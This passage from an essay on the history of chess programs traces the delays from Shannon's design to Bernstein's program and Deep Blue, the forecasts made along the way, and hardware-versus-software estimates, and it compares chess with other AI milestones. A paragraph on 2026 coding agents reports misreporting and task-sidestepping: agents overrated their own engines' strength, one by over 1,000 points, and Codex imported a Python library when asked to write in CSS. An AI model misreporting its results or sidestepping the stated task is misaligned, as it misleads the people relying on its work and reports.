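The last column below assumes that everyone worked full time for the whole period, so it gives an upper limit.

| Project | People | Period | At most, in person-years |
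|---|---|---|---|
| Prinz | one, in spare time | 1949 to November 1951 | 3 |
| Los Alamos | six credited | no record of the hours | unknown |
| Bernstein | four authors of the 1958 paper | about two years | 8 |
| Kotok and McCarthy | five students | 1959 to 1962 | about 15 |

The true figures are surely much lower, because Prinz had a job at Ferranti, the students had courses, and Bernstein worked alone for part of the time.

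The two-year figure for Bernstein's work is uncertain. Some histories say IBM hired him in 1956, and two years of work from then would have ended in 1958, a year after the usual date for the first run. The same histories call him a US intercollegiate champion, which other records don't support, so the hiring date may be wrong too.

Program length gives a second estimate of programming time. A common rule of thumb is that a programmer produces about ten finished instructions a day, including time for planning and testing. The Los Alamos program filled 600 words, or at most 1,200 instructions, so at that rate it would have taken one person up to 120 working days, or about half a year. Bernstein's program filled about 7,000 words at one instruction a word. If all of those were instructions, it would have taken 700 working days, or about three person-years, which is consistent with four people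 working part time for two years.

The rule comes from later projects and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Even if coding took twice as long as the rule predicts, the Los Alamos program would have taken one person a year, or six people two months. Coding therefore explains only a small part of the four years that MANIAC had no chess program. It explains far more of Bernstein's delay, since his program was much longer and the 704 was new.

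### I. J. Good's five-year plan

I. J. Good published his 29-point plan in 1968 as "A Five-Year Plan for Automatic Chess". He estimated that three people could write a good chess program in five years. That is 15 person-years, five times the estimate for Bernstein's program.

He wanted the program to express its evaluation as a probability of winning, and to search furthest where more analysis was likely to change that probability. He called this likelihood of change the position's agitation. For example, the program should stop at a position it rates at 60% if a little more analysis would probably leave the estimate near 60%, but go on if the estimate might move to 20% or 90%. This is a more general version of Shannon's test for a quiet position. But the program has to estimate, before doing the analysis, how much its evaluation will change, and that was no easier to program than Shannon's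 unspecified function for choosing moves.

Nobody seems to have carried out the plan, so we can't say whether five years was right. It was certainly more than was needed for a program that played like a fair club player. Richard Greenblatt and others at MIT had already written Mac Hack in far less than 15 person-years, and it beat a person in a tournament in 1967. Good presumably had a stronger program in mind. His estimate suggests that by 1968 a well-informed person expected most of the labour to go into deciding what the program should do, since coding the basic game had become routine.

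### Who controlled the machines

MANIAC's main job was weapons calculation. Chess may have had to wait for a gap in that work, but this is conjecture. The reasons Stein and Ulam gave in print concern only the machine's speed, and nobody in the group seems to have recorded when they first thought of programming chess.

Their games took little machine time. The two against people lasted 61 moves in total, or about 12 hours at 12 minutes a move, which a laboratory could spare over a few nights. One full-board game at the same search depth would have taken 50 to 80 hours. That would have been much harder to justify to colleagues who needed the machine for bomb calculations.

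*Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) recounts that in 1965 the mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to defend using expensive computer time for correspondence chess at the Institute of Theoretical and Experimental Physics in Moscow. He replied that chess was "the drosophila of artificial intelligence", meaning that it could do for the new field what the fruit fly had done for genetics. Several chess programs existed by then, so anyone asking for the same computer time in 1952 would have had a weaker case.

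The MIT students were not entitled to time on any machine. At five to 20 minutes a move, the program would have needed between three and 13 hours on the 7090 to play its side of a 40-move game. That may be why it had played only parts of four games by 1962.

IBM had more reason to welcome chess. The film and the *Scientific American* article were good publicity, and a chess program could also help the company recruit programmers. Ensmenger writes that IBM's early programmers included several chess players, one of them a US Open champion, and that advertisements for programming jobs often asked for an aptitude for chess or music.

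According to later accounts, IBM turned against such research around 1960. Shareholders supposedly asked why the company was paying for games, and its salesmen didn't want customers' managers to worry about "thinking machines". These accounts rest largely on people's recollections. The change in attitude might explain why IBM didn't follow up Bernstein's program, but it can't have delayed the program, which was already running by then. Bernstein himself explained in 1958 that other IBM projects had left him too busy to play much chess with the 704.

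At Manchester, Turing had access to a computer but turned to biology and left his chess code unfinished. Historians' frequent inference that he had lost interest in chess seems too strong, since he sat through the long hand simulation against Glennie in 1952. His remark that people had better things to do than make a machine solve chess problems is the closest we have to a documented explanation, although he was writing about computer users in general.

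Prinz's and Newell's reasons for stopping are also on record. Prinz stopped because a harder problem would have taken the computer hours, but Newell's reason had little to do with the computer's speed.

### Why chess became the standard experiment

By the end of the 1970s chess was getting far more attention. Most early researchers said they chose it for its exact rules and clear goal. Ensmenger finds this explanation incomplete, because draughts, Nim and Go also have exact rules. He gives more weight to what people had already developed around chess. Players had a notation for recording games, many books of openings and endgame puzzles for testing a program, a numerical rating system, and tournaments with settled procedures. Correspondence players were used to opponents they never saw. Chess also had prestige as a sign of intelligence, and many programmers already played it.

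His second explanation is minimax search. It was easy to program, it kept working despite small mistakes, and a programmer could change the evaluation function without changing the rest of the program. It also improved with better hardware. Chess researchers could therefore report measurable progress every year, when most other AI researchers could not. This was valuable because a critical British review, the Lighthill report, had contributed to cuts in AI funding in the 1970s. Matches between American and Soviet programs brought publicity, and from 1980 the Fredkin Prize offered $100,000 for a program that beat the world champion.

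Ensmenger thinks this hurt the field. Researchers worked on searching faster and winning tournaments, and produced little theory about human thought or about computing in general. He quotes John McCarthy's 1997 complaint that if geneticists had spent their time breeding racing fruit flies, "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

Ensmenger writes that minimax performance "scaled linearly" with hardware. This is true of the number of positions searched, but searching one ply deeper takes about 30 times as many positions in a full search, and about 5.5 times as many (√30) with perfectly ordered alpha-beta. Depth therefore rises steadily only if computer speed keeps multiplying, as it did. Ensmenger also contrasts minimax with Shannon's selective type B, but Bernstein's selective program used minimax too. Shannon's types A and B differ in which moves they search.

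The main argument fits the 1970s well, and it suggests why so little happened in the 1950s. Before the first program ran, there was nothing to rate and no yearly progress to show. About 14 people in total, few of them full time, worked on the projects of Prinz, Los Alamos, Bernstein, and Newell, Shaw and Simon. Thousands of chess programs followed once the first ones had shown that an ordinary programmer could write one.

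### Chess engines written by coding agents

AI coding agents can now write a chess program with very little human labour, which gives a rough check on how much of the delay in early chess programs was due to programming. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (Acher and Jézéquel, 2026) reports on 34 chess engines that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex produced in 17 programming languages between February and April 2026.

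Acher ran every session himself on one workstation. His opening prompt, given in a repost of his account on the website Lifeboat, begins "I want to build a chess engine in X programming language" and asks for an Elo rating at the end. After that he installed missing tools, passed on error messages and asked for stronger play, but avoided naming any algorithm or data structure. A later check of 374 follow-up prompts found that he had kept to this. Most sessions ended when the engine could play whole games and had stopped improving.

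Acher and Jézéquel measured the engines' strength by playing them against five opponents of known rating, and used games among the engines to place the weaker ones. The costs below use one price for all tokens (the word fragments that the models read and write), so they differ from the actual bills.

| Language | Agent | Prompts | Cost | Measured rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | Claude Code | 3 | $2 | 2096 ± 132 |
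| Rust | Claude Code | 55 | $103 | 1989 ± 105 |
| Assembly | Codex | 12 | $66 | 1403 ± 196 |
| C | Codex | 4 | $22 | 1402 ± 73 |
| COBOL | Codex | 24 | $474 | 1365 ± 80 |
| APL | Codex | 26 | $156 | 686 ± 205 |

Thirty-four engines in two and a half months averages just over two days each, although sessions may have overlapped. The assembly engine is the best comparison with the 1950s, because the agent wrote about 9,500 lines of it in a language close to the machine's own instructions. At ten lines a day, that would take one person about four years.

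The ratings are weak evidence about the 1950s, because the computers are so different. The fastest of the C engines searched about 4.2 million positions a second, roughly 700,000 times as many as Bernstein's program. The choice of language still mattered on modern hardware. When Codex translated the Java engine into Rust and into COBOL, keeping the same design, the Rust version was rated 1922 and the COBOL version 1404.

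The agents also needed supervision. When asked to write an engine in CSS, a language for styling web pages, Codex at first imported a Python chess library to handle the chess. One of its Rust engines used a library for the board and the legal moves, so Codex wrote only the search and the evaluation. Most agents overrated their own engines, usually by 200 Elo points or more. The agent that wrote the assembly engine claimed a rating of 2481, more than 1,000 points too high, partly because such self-tests used too few games and too little time per move.

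*Sable 1.6* (Hogarth, 2026) describes a stronger engine that Hogarth built with Claude in about a week. He says Claude wrote the code and suggested most of the technical choices. He set the goals, ran the training and tests on his own PC, and dropped changes that didn't help. The engine scores positions with a small neural network trained on games the engine played against itself. From 640 games against four rated engines, Hogarth estimates its strength at about 3200 on a scale for chess engines, which isn't directly comparable with human ratings. No independent rating list had confirmed the figure when he announced it.

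Work that took Bernstein's group about two years now takes days, partly because agents write and check code faster and partly because they learned decades of chess programming in training. Acher and Jézéquel found no engine whose code was a recognizable copy of a well-known one, but some details clearly came from existing chess programming. They examined how 26 engines follow captures until a position is quiet, and 19 used the chess programmers' term "stand pat". Eleven skipped captures that could not gain enough, all with a margin of 900 to 950 hundredths of a pawn, which is about the value of a queen and the range given in a standard online reference. Bernstein, by contrast, spent six months on chess openings before he found a workable approach.

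The agents could also test their programs immediately. Programmers have published the exact number of positions that legal moves lead to from a given starting point, so a wrong count reveals a mistake in the rules within seconds. In the typical session, the agent ran such a test by its second step. Bernstein had no published counts to compare with, and a bug that made his program resign on its first move could waste a turn on the machine.

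The experiments therefore combine the time saved by less coding, ready-made ideas and a computer that is always available. Giving an agent only Shannon's paper and a simulated IBM 704 would restore the 704's instruction set and small memory, but it wouldn't remove what the agent already knows about chess programs. Removing that knowledge would require training a capable model only on text written up to 1950.

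## From the first full game to the world champion, 1958 to 1997

Alex Bernstein's program played the full game in 1957, at about the level of a beginner, and Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997. This second delay, about 40 years, was roughly five times as long as the first, from Shannon's talk to Bernstein's program. It is also easier to follow, because programs entered tournaments and earned ratings from 1967 on.

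### Moscow against Stanford

Progress was slow at first. In 1965 Alexander Kronrod still considered Kotok's program the best in the United States, although nobody had worked on it since 1962. When McCarthy visited Moscow that year, Kronrod's group at the Institute of Theoretical and Experimental Physics (ITEP) challenged him to a match. The two sides played by telegraph, starting on 22 November 1966, and the match took about nine months.

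The two programs were nearly pure examples of Shannon's two strategies. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Stanford-ITEP Match*, Kotok's program considered four moves at the first ply, three at the second, two at the third and fourth, and one at each of the next four. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 lines of eight plies each. The ITEP program searched every move, to three plies in two of the games and five in the other two. According to the wiki's *ITEP Chess Program*, it used alpha-beta pruning. Even with perfect move ordering, though, a five-ply search with 30 moves per position must evaluate 30³ + 30² − 1 = 27,899 final positions. The Soviet team ran the ITEP program on an M-20, a weaker computer than the Americans' IBM 7090.

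Both three-ply games were drawn under an agreement to stop at move 40, because neither program could play an endgame. ITEP won both five-ply games, in 19 and 41 moves. At the end of the shorter one, Kotok's program had only two legal moves, and it chose the one that allowed immediate checkmate over the one that would have lost its queen. The former world champion Mikhail Botvinnik wrote that the program's rule for rejecting moves "threw out the baby with the bath water".

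Four games are not many. Still, the ITEP team changed little except the depth between the first two games and the last two, and their score went from one point out of two to two out of two. (One account on the wiki has the American program playing without alpha-beta pruning, contrary to the usual history. With 48 lines to search, it would hardly have mattered.)

Building the Soviet program took much longer than winning its match. In *Programming a computer to play chess*, Adel'son-Vel'skii, Arlazarov and colleagues (1970) date their work on the M-20 to 1961–1966. Some of them went on to write Kaissa, which won the first world computer championship in 1974. Kronrod lost his post after signing a letter in defence of a mathematician whom the authorities had put in an asylum. The institute's physicists, who resented the computer time spent on games, used the resulting Party reprimand to get rid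 of him.

### Mac Hack and Hubert Dreyfus

Richard Greenblatt, a student at MIT and a good chess player, read a description of Kotok's program in 1965 and thought he could do better. *The Greenblatt Chess Program* (Greenblatt, Eastlake and Crocker, 1967) dates the start of work on their program, Mac Hack, to mid-November 1966. Mac Hack had its first public demonstration about two months later, when it played a tournament game in Boston in January 1967. Other accounts have Greenblatt starting earlier, but even then the delay was under two years.

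Mac Hack was selective, like Kotok's program, but much less so. In tournament games it considered up to 15 moves at each of the first two plies, chosen with the help of about 50 rules drawn from Greenblatt's knowledge of chess. Decades later Greenblatt told Kotok that considering seven moves at each of two plies would have worked better than Kotok's narrow search to eight plies.

Mac Hack lost its first tournament game and had a rating of 1239 in February. Over four tournaments in 1967 it won three games, drew three and lost twelve. By the end of 1968 its rating was about 1529, close to the average for American tournament players. ChessBase quotes Greenblatt's recollection that its best results were a win against a player rated 1720 and a draw with one rated 1880. In a review of the paper, *R68-23 The Greenblatt Chess Program*, Kuck (1968) called Mac Hack the first program to play "a creditable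 amateur tournament game". Chess programs had therefore taken about ten years to progress from beginner to ordinary club player.

Mac Hack also beat Hubert Dreyfus, an MIT philosopher and the best-known critic of AI research. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for RAND, Dreyfus had written that a ten-year-old novice beat Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in 1960, and that no program yet played even amateur chess. He was describing existing programs, but people often say he claimed that no computer could beat a ten-year-old at chess. He later complained that people had turned his statements into a prophecy.

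Dreyfus did argue more generally that a strong player zeroes in on the important part of the board without counting through the alternatives, that programs could only count, and that the methods of the time were therefore close to their limit. He was right about the difference between people and programs, and Deep Blue won by counting on a scale nobody in 1965 had imagined. But he was wrong about the limit, and the first sign of that came within two years, when he lost to Mac Hack.

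### Why programmers went back to searching every move

Shannon had expected type A programs, which search every move to a fixed depth, to play slowly and badly. In 1970 most programmers agreed with him and wrote selective programs. Larry Atkin, David Slate and Keith Gorlen, students at Northwestern University, had started one called Chess in 1968. Slate and Atkin switched to searching every move in version 4.0, which was the North American champion in 1973. The selective program Chaos still tied for first place in the 1980 world championship, so Ensmenger slightly overstates the change when he writes that almost everyone abandoned the selective approach after Chess 4.0.

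Mistakes in selection add up over a game. If a program's rules keep the best move 95% of the time, the program will fail to consider the best move about twice in a 40-move game, and one such failure can be enough to lose against a decent opponent. More careful rules take more time at every position, which leaves less time for searching.

Alpha-beta pruning also made selection less necessary. One good reply is enough to reject a bad move, so the search itself eliminates most bad moves with little computation, based on the moves that follow them.

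Two further techniques helped. In the first, *iterative deepening*, the program searches to one ply, then starts again and searches to two, then three, and so on, each time starting with the moves that did best in the previous round. If each round takes six times as long as the one before, the earlier rounds add only 1/6 + 1/36 + … = 20% to the time of the final round, and the better move ordering usually saves more than that.

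The other is the *transposition table*, which Mac Hack introduced. Different orders of the same moves often lead to the same position, so the program stores each result and looks it up if the position recurs. Regan describes the usual way of labelling positions in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. The programmer assigns a fixed random 64-bit number to each combination of piece and square. This takes 768 numbers for the 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares, plus 13 for whose turn it is, castling rights and *en passant*. A position's label is the exclusive-or of its numbers. Applying exclusive-or with the same number twice cancels it out, so after a move the program can remove the piece's old number and add its new one without looking at the rest of the board.

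Marsland gives two pieces of evidence that searching every move was the better choice. Cray Blitz, the world champion program of 1983, began as a selective program. Its programmers found that the time saved was often not worth the risk, and they gave up selection once they had a faster computer. In 1980 Belle, which searched every move, beat Chaos convincingly in a play-off for the world title. Marsland calls this perhaps the best evidence that deeper search makes up for missing knowledge, but it isn't very clean evidence because Belle had special-purpose chess hardware and Chaos did not.

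The successful programs also kept half of Shannon's type B: after the full search, they followed captures until the position was quiet.

### Botvinnik's Pioneer

Botvinnik, an electrical engineer who had held the world title three times between 1948 and 1963, wanted a program that chose moves the way a master does. He published his design in 1968, and in the early 1970s programmers at a power-engineering institute in Moscow began work on the program, called Pioneer.

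Pioneer was meant to start by identifying enemy pieces worth attacking. For each one, it would trace the paths by which its own pieces could reach the target, then the paths by which the opponent could block or defend, then its own answers to those. It would search only the moves on these paths, which in principle allows very long lines with very few branches. In the late 1970s the program solved a few composed endgame studies this way, some of them far too deep for any full search of the time.

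Botvinnik's program never played competitive chess. It was not ready for the 1977 world computer championship or any later one, and he was still working on a successor when he died in 1995. By then, 27 years after the design, he had demonstrated it on selected endgames but never on a full game. A master can recognize the relevant paths in a crowded position, but Botvinnik, one of the strongest players in history, worked for decades without managing to describe how masters do this in enough detail for a program. Newell, Shaw and Simon's program and I. J. Good's plan had run into similar difficulties.

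### From club player to master to champion

The table gives approximate speeds and search depths for the leading programs, along with their ratings from American tournaments. The depths for Deep Thought and Deep Blue exclude extensions along forcing lines.

| Program | Years | Positions a second | Depth | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mac Hack | 1967–68 | 10 | selective | 1239, later 1529 |
| Chess 4.5 and 4.6 | 1976–78 | 1,500 (version 4.5) | 5 to 6 plies | 1722, later 2040 |
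| Belle | 1983 | 160,000 | 8 plies | about 2200 |
| Deep Thought | 1988–89 | 700,000 | about 10 plies | 2552 |
| Deep Blue | 1997 | 200 million | 12 to 13 plies | none |

Chess 4.5 won all five of its games in the class B section of a California tournament in July 1976, and the following February it won the Minnesota Open with five wins and one loss. It ran on some of the fastest general-purpose computers available.

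Ken Thompson and Joe Condon at Bell Laboratories took a different route. Their machine, Belle, had circuits built to generate moves and evaluate positions, which made it about a hundred times as fast as Chess 4.5. In 1983 it earned the rating of an American master and collected $5,000 from the Fredkin Prize fund. (Cray Blitz had reached a provisional rating of 2258 two years earlier.)

Feng-hsiung Hsu and fellow students at Carnegie Mellon University then put a similar move generator on a single chip. Marsland reports that people called the resulting machine, Deep Thought, "Belle on a chip". In November 1988 it beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament and shared first place ahead of the former world champion Mikhail Tal. It won the $10,000 Fredkin prize for reaching a rating of 2500 in August 1989. Kasparov beat it in both games of a match that October.

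Researchers disagreed at this point about whether more speed would be enough. Hans Berliner, whose machine HiTech was Deep Thought's main rival, concluded from games between versions of his program that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not reach world championship level in the foreseeable future. Hsu's group projected that searching 14 or 15 plies, with extensions, would give a rating of 3400. Regan judges that Deep Blue fell between the two predictions. Berliner's claim was never properly tested, because IBM, which had hired Hsu and his colleague Murray Campbell, added a great deal of chess knowledge to Deep Blue as well as speed.

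Deep Blue had 480 chess chips attached to a 30-node IBM computer. Sources disagree about how deep it searched. Ensmenger gives 17 to 18 plies, but a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Regan cites, gives 13. The lower figure fits the machine's speed better. It examined 36 billion positions in three minutes, enough for a full search of between 13 and 14 plies if each ply multiplies the number of positions by six. At that rate, a full search of 17 plies would have taken about a day per move, and one of 18 plies nearly six days. The higher figure may include the extensions.

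Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996 and lost the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. As evidence of which was stronger, the second result is thin. If two equal players draw half their games, about three in four of their six-game matches will still have a winner. Regan has also rated the moves themselves, by comparing them with the choices of a stronger, later program:

| Match | Deep Blue's moves | Kasparov's moves |
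|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 2915 ± 200 | 2610 ± 235 |
| 1997 | 2850 ± 190 | 2585 ± 260 |

By these estimates, Deep Blue played slightly better in the match it lost, though the margins of error are too wide to be sure. Kasparov played about 200 points below his usual rating in both matches. The 1997 match is a well-documented demonstration that a computer *could* beat the champion, but programs were not clearly better than the best humans until several years later.

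### The predictions

Simon and Newell made the most famous forecast in a November 1957 lecture, printed in January 1958. They predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. Ten years later, the best American program had a rating of about 1,500 at most.

In 1968 the Scottish player David Levy bet that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. *Chess and Informatics*, a set of lecture slides, names McCarthy and Newell as his opponents in the bet and puts the stake at $1,000; other accounts name Donald Michie instead of Newell. Levy was an International Master, the title below grandmaster, rated between 2300 and 2400. In September 1978 he beat Chess 4.7, then the strongest program, though it won one game. The slides give the score as 4½–1½ and other accounts as 3½–1½, apparently because Levy had already won after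 five of the planned six games. He finally lost to a program in December 1989, when Deep Thought beat him 4–0.

At a 1984 conference, a panel of chess programmers discussed when a computer would be the "unassailed expert" at the game. Being unassailed takes more than winning one match, so the table compares their answers with both the 1997 match and 2006, when programs on ordinary computers were clearly ahead of the best human players.

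| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | champion by 1967 | 1997 | 30 years too early |
| Levy's opponents, 1968 | a program beats Levy by 1978 | 1989 | 11 years too early |
| Monty Newborn, 1984 | 1989 | 1997 to 2006 | 8 to 17 years too early |
| Tony Scherzer and Bob Hyatt, 1984 | about 2000 | 1997 to 2006 | between 3 years too late and 6 too early |
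| Tony Marsland, 1984 | never, or not until the limits of human skill are known | 1997 to 2006 | far too late |

Levy was right, but his prediction covered only ten years. Simon and Newell expected the climb to take a quarter of the time it did. They had no trend to extrapolate, because in 1957 one program had just started to play. By 1984 there were 17 years of ratings. A straight line from Mac Hack's 1529 at the end of 1968 to Belle's 2200 in 1983 reaches 2800, roughly Kasparov's rating, in about 1997. The close match with the actual date is partly luck. A line from Mac Hack through Chess 4.6's rating of 2040 in 1978 gives about 1992, and American ratings don't match international ones exactly. Still, either line would have been more accurate than every forecast in the table except Scherzer and Hyatt's.

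### What an extra ply was worth

Thompson had Belle play itself to find out how rating depends on search depth. In his first experiment, one copy searched a ply deeper than the other, and each pair of depths played 20 games. The three-ply version scored 4 out of 20 against the four-ply version, which corresponds to a rating difference of 400 × log₁₀(16/4) = 241 points. The four-ply version scored 5½ out of 20 against the five-ply version, a rating difference of 168 points. With only 20 games per pair, each rating difference could easily be off by 100 points.

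In a larger experiment, versions of Belle searching four to nine plies deep played each other, with 20 games for each pairing and 300 in all. Thompson found a steady gain of around 200 rating points per ply up to about seven plies, and smaller gains beyond that. Newborn's rule of thumb, based on existing programs, was 100 points for each doubling of speed. Each extra ply took Belle about 5.5 times as long, or nearly two and a half doublings, so the rule implies about 250 points per ply, a little more than Thompson measured.

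Games between copies of one program probably exaggerate the value of searching deeper, because the deeper copy examines everything its opponent examines and a bit more. A person may choose good or bad moves for entirely different reasons.

Thompson also extrapolated, and he recalled in 2005 that his calculations of the early 1980s, which he called "fake-y", had put world-class play at 12 or 13 plies. That was almost exactly right. Belle searched eight plies and was rated 2200, while Deep Blue searched 12 or 13 and was roughly as strong as Kasparov, a gain of about 130 points a ply. Some of that came from Deep Blue's better evaluation, so the gain from depth alone had dropped well below 200 points a ply.

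### Hardware and software

Bernstein's program examined about six positions a second and Deep Blue examined 200 million, a factor of 33 million, or 25 doublings in 40 years. At 80 rating points per doubling, speed alone could explain a gain of some 2,000 points. But speed depends on the program as well as the hardware. Bernstein's program was slow because of how it chose moves, and the Los Alamos program, on an older machine, examined about 50 times as many positions per second.

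A cleaner way to separate the two is to run a new program on old hardware. Hippke, who has published several such experiments online, did this in 2020 with Stockfish 8, a leading chess program from 2016. He had it play thousands of games against slower versions of itself and against older programs, then converted the speeds into those of earlier computers. Stockfish's rating fell to 2850, about Kasparov's level, at 68 million instructions per second. A personal computer with a 486 processor, on sale in 1994, could run 70 million. On this estimate, a 1994 desktop computer running Stockfish 8 could have done what Deep Blue did in 1997.

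Hippke later listed a personal computer of 1995 on which Stockfish examines 6,200 positions a second, or 1.1 million in three minutes. Deep Blue examined about 32,000 times as many in that time. Stockfish needs so few because it searches selectively, as the programs of the 1960s did, but more safely. It searches weaker-looking moves to a smaller depth instead of discarding them, and searches a move again if it turns out better than expected. It also tries letting the opponent move twice in a row, and if its position is still good, it cuts that line short. Regan writes that with such methods each extra ply multiplies the work by less than two, compared with about six for alpha-beta pruning alone.

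The estimate has weaknesses that partly cancel out. Hippke gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory throughout, far more than a 486 normally had, which inflates its estimated strength. Games between copies of a program exaggerate differences, so the estimate may overstate how many rating points Stockfish lost when it was slowed down. The most serious problem is that Stockfish's developers tuned it with huge numbers of test games on modern computers, so programmers in 1994 could hardly have produced it, even though they could have run it.

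In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the AI safety researcher Christiano (2021) divided progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. A new program on a new computer benefits from all three, so he proposed two matches to separate them and offered up to $10,000 for carrying them out. In one, the old program runs on its old hardware, and the experimenter finds how little computing the new program needs to beat it. In the other, the new program runs on new hardware, and the experimenter finds how much computing the old program needs to keep up. The first match measures improvement at the job the old program was built for, while the second also includes the adaptation to bigger computers.

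Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, reported a match of the second kind, having found no old program on a modern machine in a large rating list. He compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much computing to match the newer one. A good home computer became about eight times as fast in those years, which closed 30% to 50% of the rating gap, depending on how large the gap is taken to be. Software therefore accounted for the other 50% to 70%.

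For the first kind of match, Hippke and Christiano used Fritz, the world computer champion of 1995. Christiano concluded that Stockfish 8 could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the computing power. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a factor of 1,000, so hardware had contributed much more than software at the 1995 level of play. Software contributed more at the 2015 level, because no affordable amount of computing power would bring the old program up to it.

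So the hardware and software shares depend on the strength chosen as the target. As a rough model, suppose each extra ply multiplies the work by six for an old program and by two for a new one. To reach a depth of D plies, the old program examines 6ᴰ positions and the new one 2ᴰ, so better software reduces the work by a factor of 3ᴰ, which is 729 at six plies and 531,441 at 12. The model exaggerates the reduction, since a ply of selective search is worth less than a ply of full search, but software does matter more as the target strength rises.

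Weak programs on slow machines gain a lot from more speed, but on fast machines a programmer has to improve the software to get much further. In a test of Houdini 3, doubling the number of positions per move from 2,000 to 4,000 added 303 rating points, while doubling it from two million to four million added only 79. Regan mentions an experiment with fast machines in which a 2014 program on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old program on hardware fifty times as fast.

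From 1957 to 1997, chess programs played at Kasparov's level or below, and for most of that time well below, so hardware probably contributed more to their progress than software did. Hippke also found that Stockfish's advantage over older programs shrinks on very slow computers. An IBM 704 running modern software would have played better than Bernstein's program but would not have come near a master's level.

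### How long programs took to cross the human range

According to AI Impacts, chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level in 1957 to superhuman play in 2006, when Rybka's rating passed the highest any person had held. They gained an average of 43 rating points a year. In its study of trends in chess AI, AI Impacts instead dates superhuman play to 1997, which shortens the period to 40 years.

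Both ends of the 49 years are uncertain. The 1957 rating of about 800 comes from a graph in a book by Moravec, and AI Impacts says it could not find his source. It preferred his graph to another unsourced one, which shows a program rated above 1000 in about 1950, before any chess program had run. Bernstein's program never had a rating, and novices could beat it, so 800 is only a reasonable guess. The first rating based on tournament games is Mac Hack's 1239 in February 1967.

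The evidence for the later end is better. In 2002 and 2003, programs on commercially available computers drew three matches with Kasparov and his successor as champion, Vladimir Kramnik. In 2005 the machine Hydra beat the grandmaster Michael Adams 5½–½, and in 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2. These results agree with AI Impacts' choice of 2006 and don't rely on a rating list of games between programs. Programs entered the human range between 1957 and 1967 and rose above it between 1997 and 2006, so they took between 30 and 49 years to cross it.

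## Delays between design and demonstration in other AI capabilities

Shannon hoped that solving chess would help solve more important problems, including translation and logical deduction. Both had a working demonstration before any program played a full game of chess. To tell whether chess was unusually slow, we need to compare it with other cases, and we need a rule for choosing them so that we don't just pick examples that suit an argument.

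To qualify, a case needs a dated design, or a stated plan definite enough to check, and a dated demonstration of the same thing. Strachey's draughts program meets these requirements well, and the Logic Theorist, an early theorem-proving program, nearly does. The other cases in the table don't meet them, but people often cite these cases in arguments about AI timing.

| Capability | Design or plan | Demonstration | Delay | What had been missing |
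|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts (Strachey) | May 1951 | July 1952 | 1 y 2 m | a computer with enough memory |
| Checkers (Samuel) | 1946–49, idea only | 1952 | 3 to 6 y | a computer |
| Logic Theorist | May 1956 | August 1956, rewritten | 3 m | a language for handling lists |
| Machine translation | July 1949, proposal only | January 1954 | 4 y 6 m | a dictionary and rules |
| Go, first full game to beating a top player | about 1968 | March 2016 | about 48 y | a way to evaluate positions |
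| Convolutional networks on photographs | 1989, for handwritten digits | 2012 | 23 y | labelled images, computing power, training methods |
| Gödel machine | 2003 | none | at least 23 y | useful changes that it could prove useful |
| Automated research intern (OpenAI) | October 2025, goal only | September 2026, by its own account | 10 m | unclear |

### Draughts on the Ferranti Mark 1

Christopher Strachey was a schoolteacher who programmed in his spare time. According to Guinness World Records' *First videogame*, he chose draughts because noughts and crosses was too simple and chess was too complex. He first intended to run the program on the Pilot ACE in Teddington. History of Information's *"Game of Draughts," One of the Earliest Computer Games* dates the finished program to February 1951 and a run that used up the machine's whole memory to 30 July 1951.

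Strachey then moved to Manchester's Ferranti Mark 1, the computer Prinz used. David Link, who reconstructed the program from Strachey's papers, describes it in the Computer Conservation Society's *Resurrection* (2012). Strachey told Turing on 15 May 1951 that he had finished his "first effort at the Draughts", which Link takes to be a version for the Mark 1. Most of the surviving code dates from June and July 1952, and the papers include printouts of games. That gives a delay of about 14 months.

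The delay may have been shorter. According to Link's *God Save the King* (2016), Strachey arrived at Manchester in September 1951 with a very long program, which ran after a couple of corrections and finished by playing the national anthem. If this was the draughts program, it ran only four months after the letter. But some accounts identify it as a tool for tracing errors in other programs, so July 1952 is the safer date.

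The program scored a position by counting three points for a king and one for an ordinary piece. It had enough memory to search six plies but usually searched three to save time. At first it gave away all its pieces whenever its opponent was about to get a king, apparently because each sacrifice pushed the loss beyond the last ply it searched. To remedy this, Strachey had the program search to a second, greater depth if one of the last two moves had been a capture. This check is a simple version of Shannon's test for a quiet position.

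Strachey claimed that his draughts program played a complete game at a reasonable speed. Link points out that the program had no code to recognize the end of a game or announce a winner, so the demonstration fell slightly short of the claim.

Strachey's draughts program used search and evaluation to play against a person on the Mark 1, which Turing and Prinz had thought impossible for chess on that machine. A draughts position without captures has about eight possible moves, so looking three plies ahead leads to roughly 500 positions, compared with 27,000 in chess.

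Each draughts position also takes less work than a chess position. Strachey stored the board in three 32-bit numbers, one for the black pieces, one for the white and one for the kings, with one bit per square. Arthur Samuel of IBM used a similar scheme for his checkers program, and his 1959 article shows how much time it saved. One number has a 1 for every empty square and another has a 1 for every piece of the side to move. Samuel's program shifts the first number by four places and combines it with the second by a logical AND. This finds every piece on the board that can move forward and to the right, and takes only four instructions. A chess program of the time had to step each bishop or rook along its lines one square at a time.

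Samuel's checkers program needed 2.6 milliseconds to list the moves in a position, 1.5 to make a move and 2.4 to score the result, or at most 6.5 milliseconds in all. Bernstein's more selective chess program took about 170 milliseconds on the same model of computer.

Strachey's draughts program came three years and four months after Shannon's talk, and Bernstein's chess program came about five years after Strachey's. Those five years are a rough estimate of how much chess added to the delay. The estimate is probably a little too high, because Strachey was an exceptionally good programmer and Bernstein started late.

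### Samuel's checkers program

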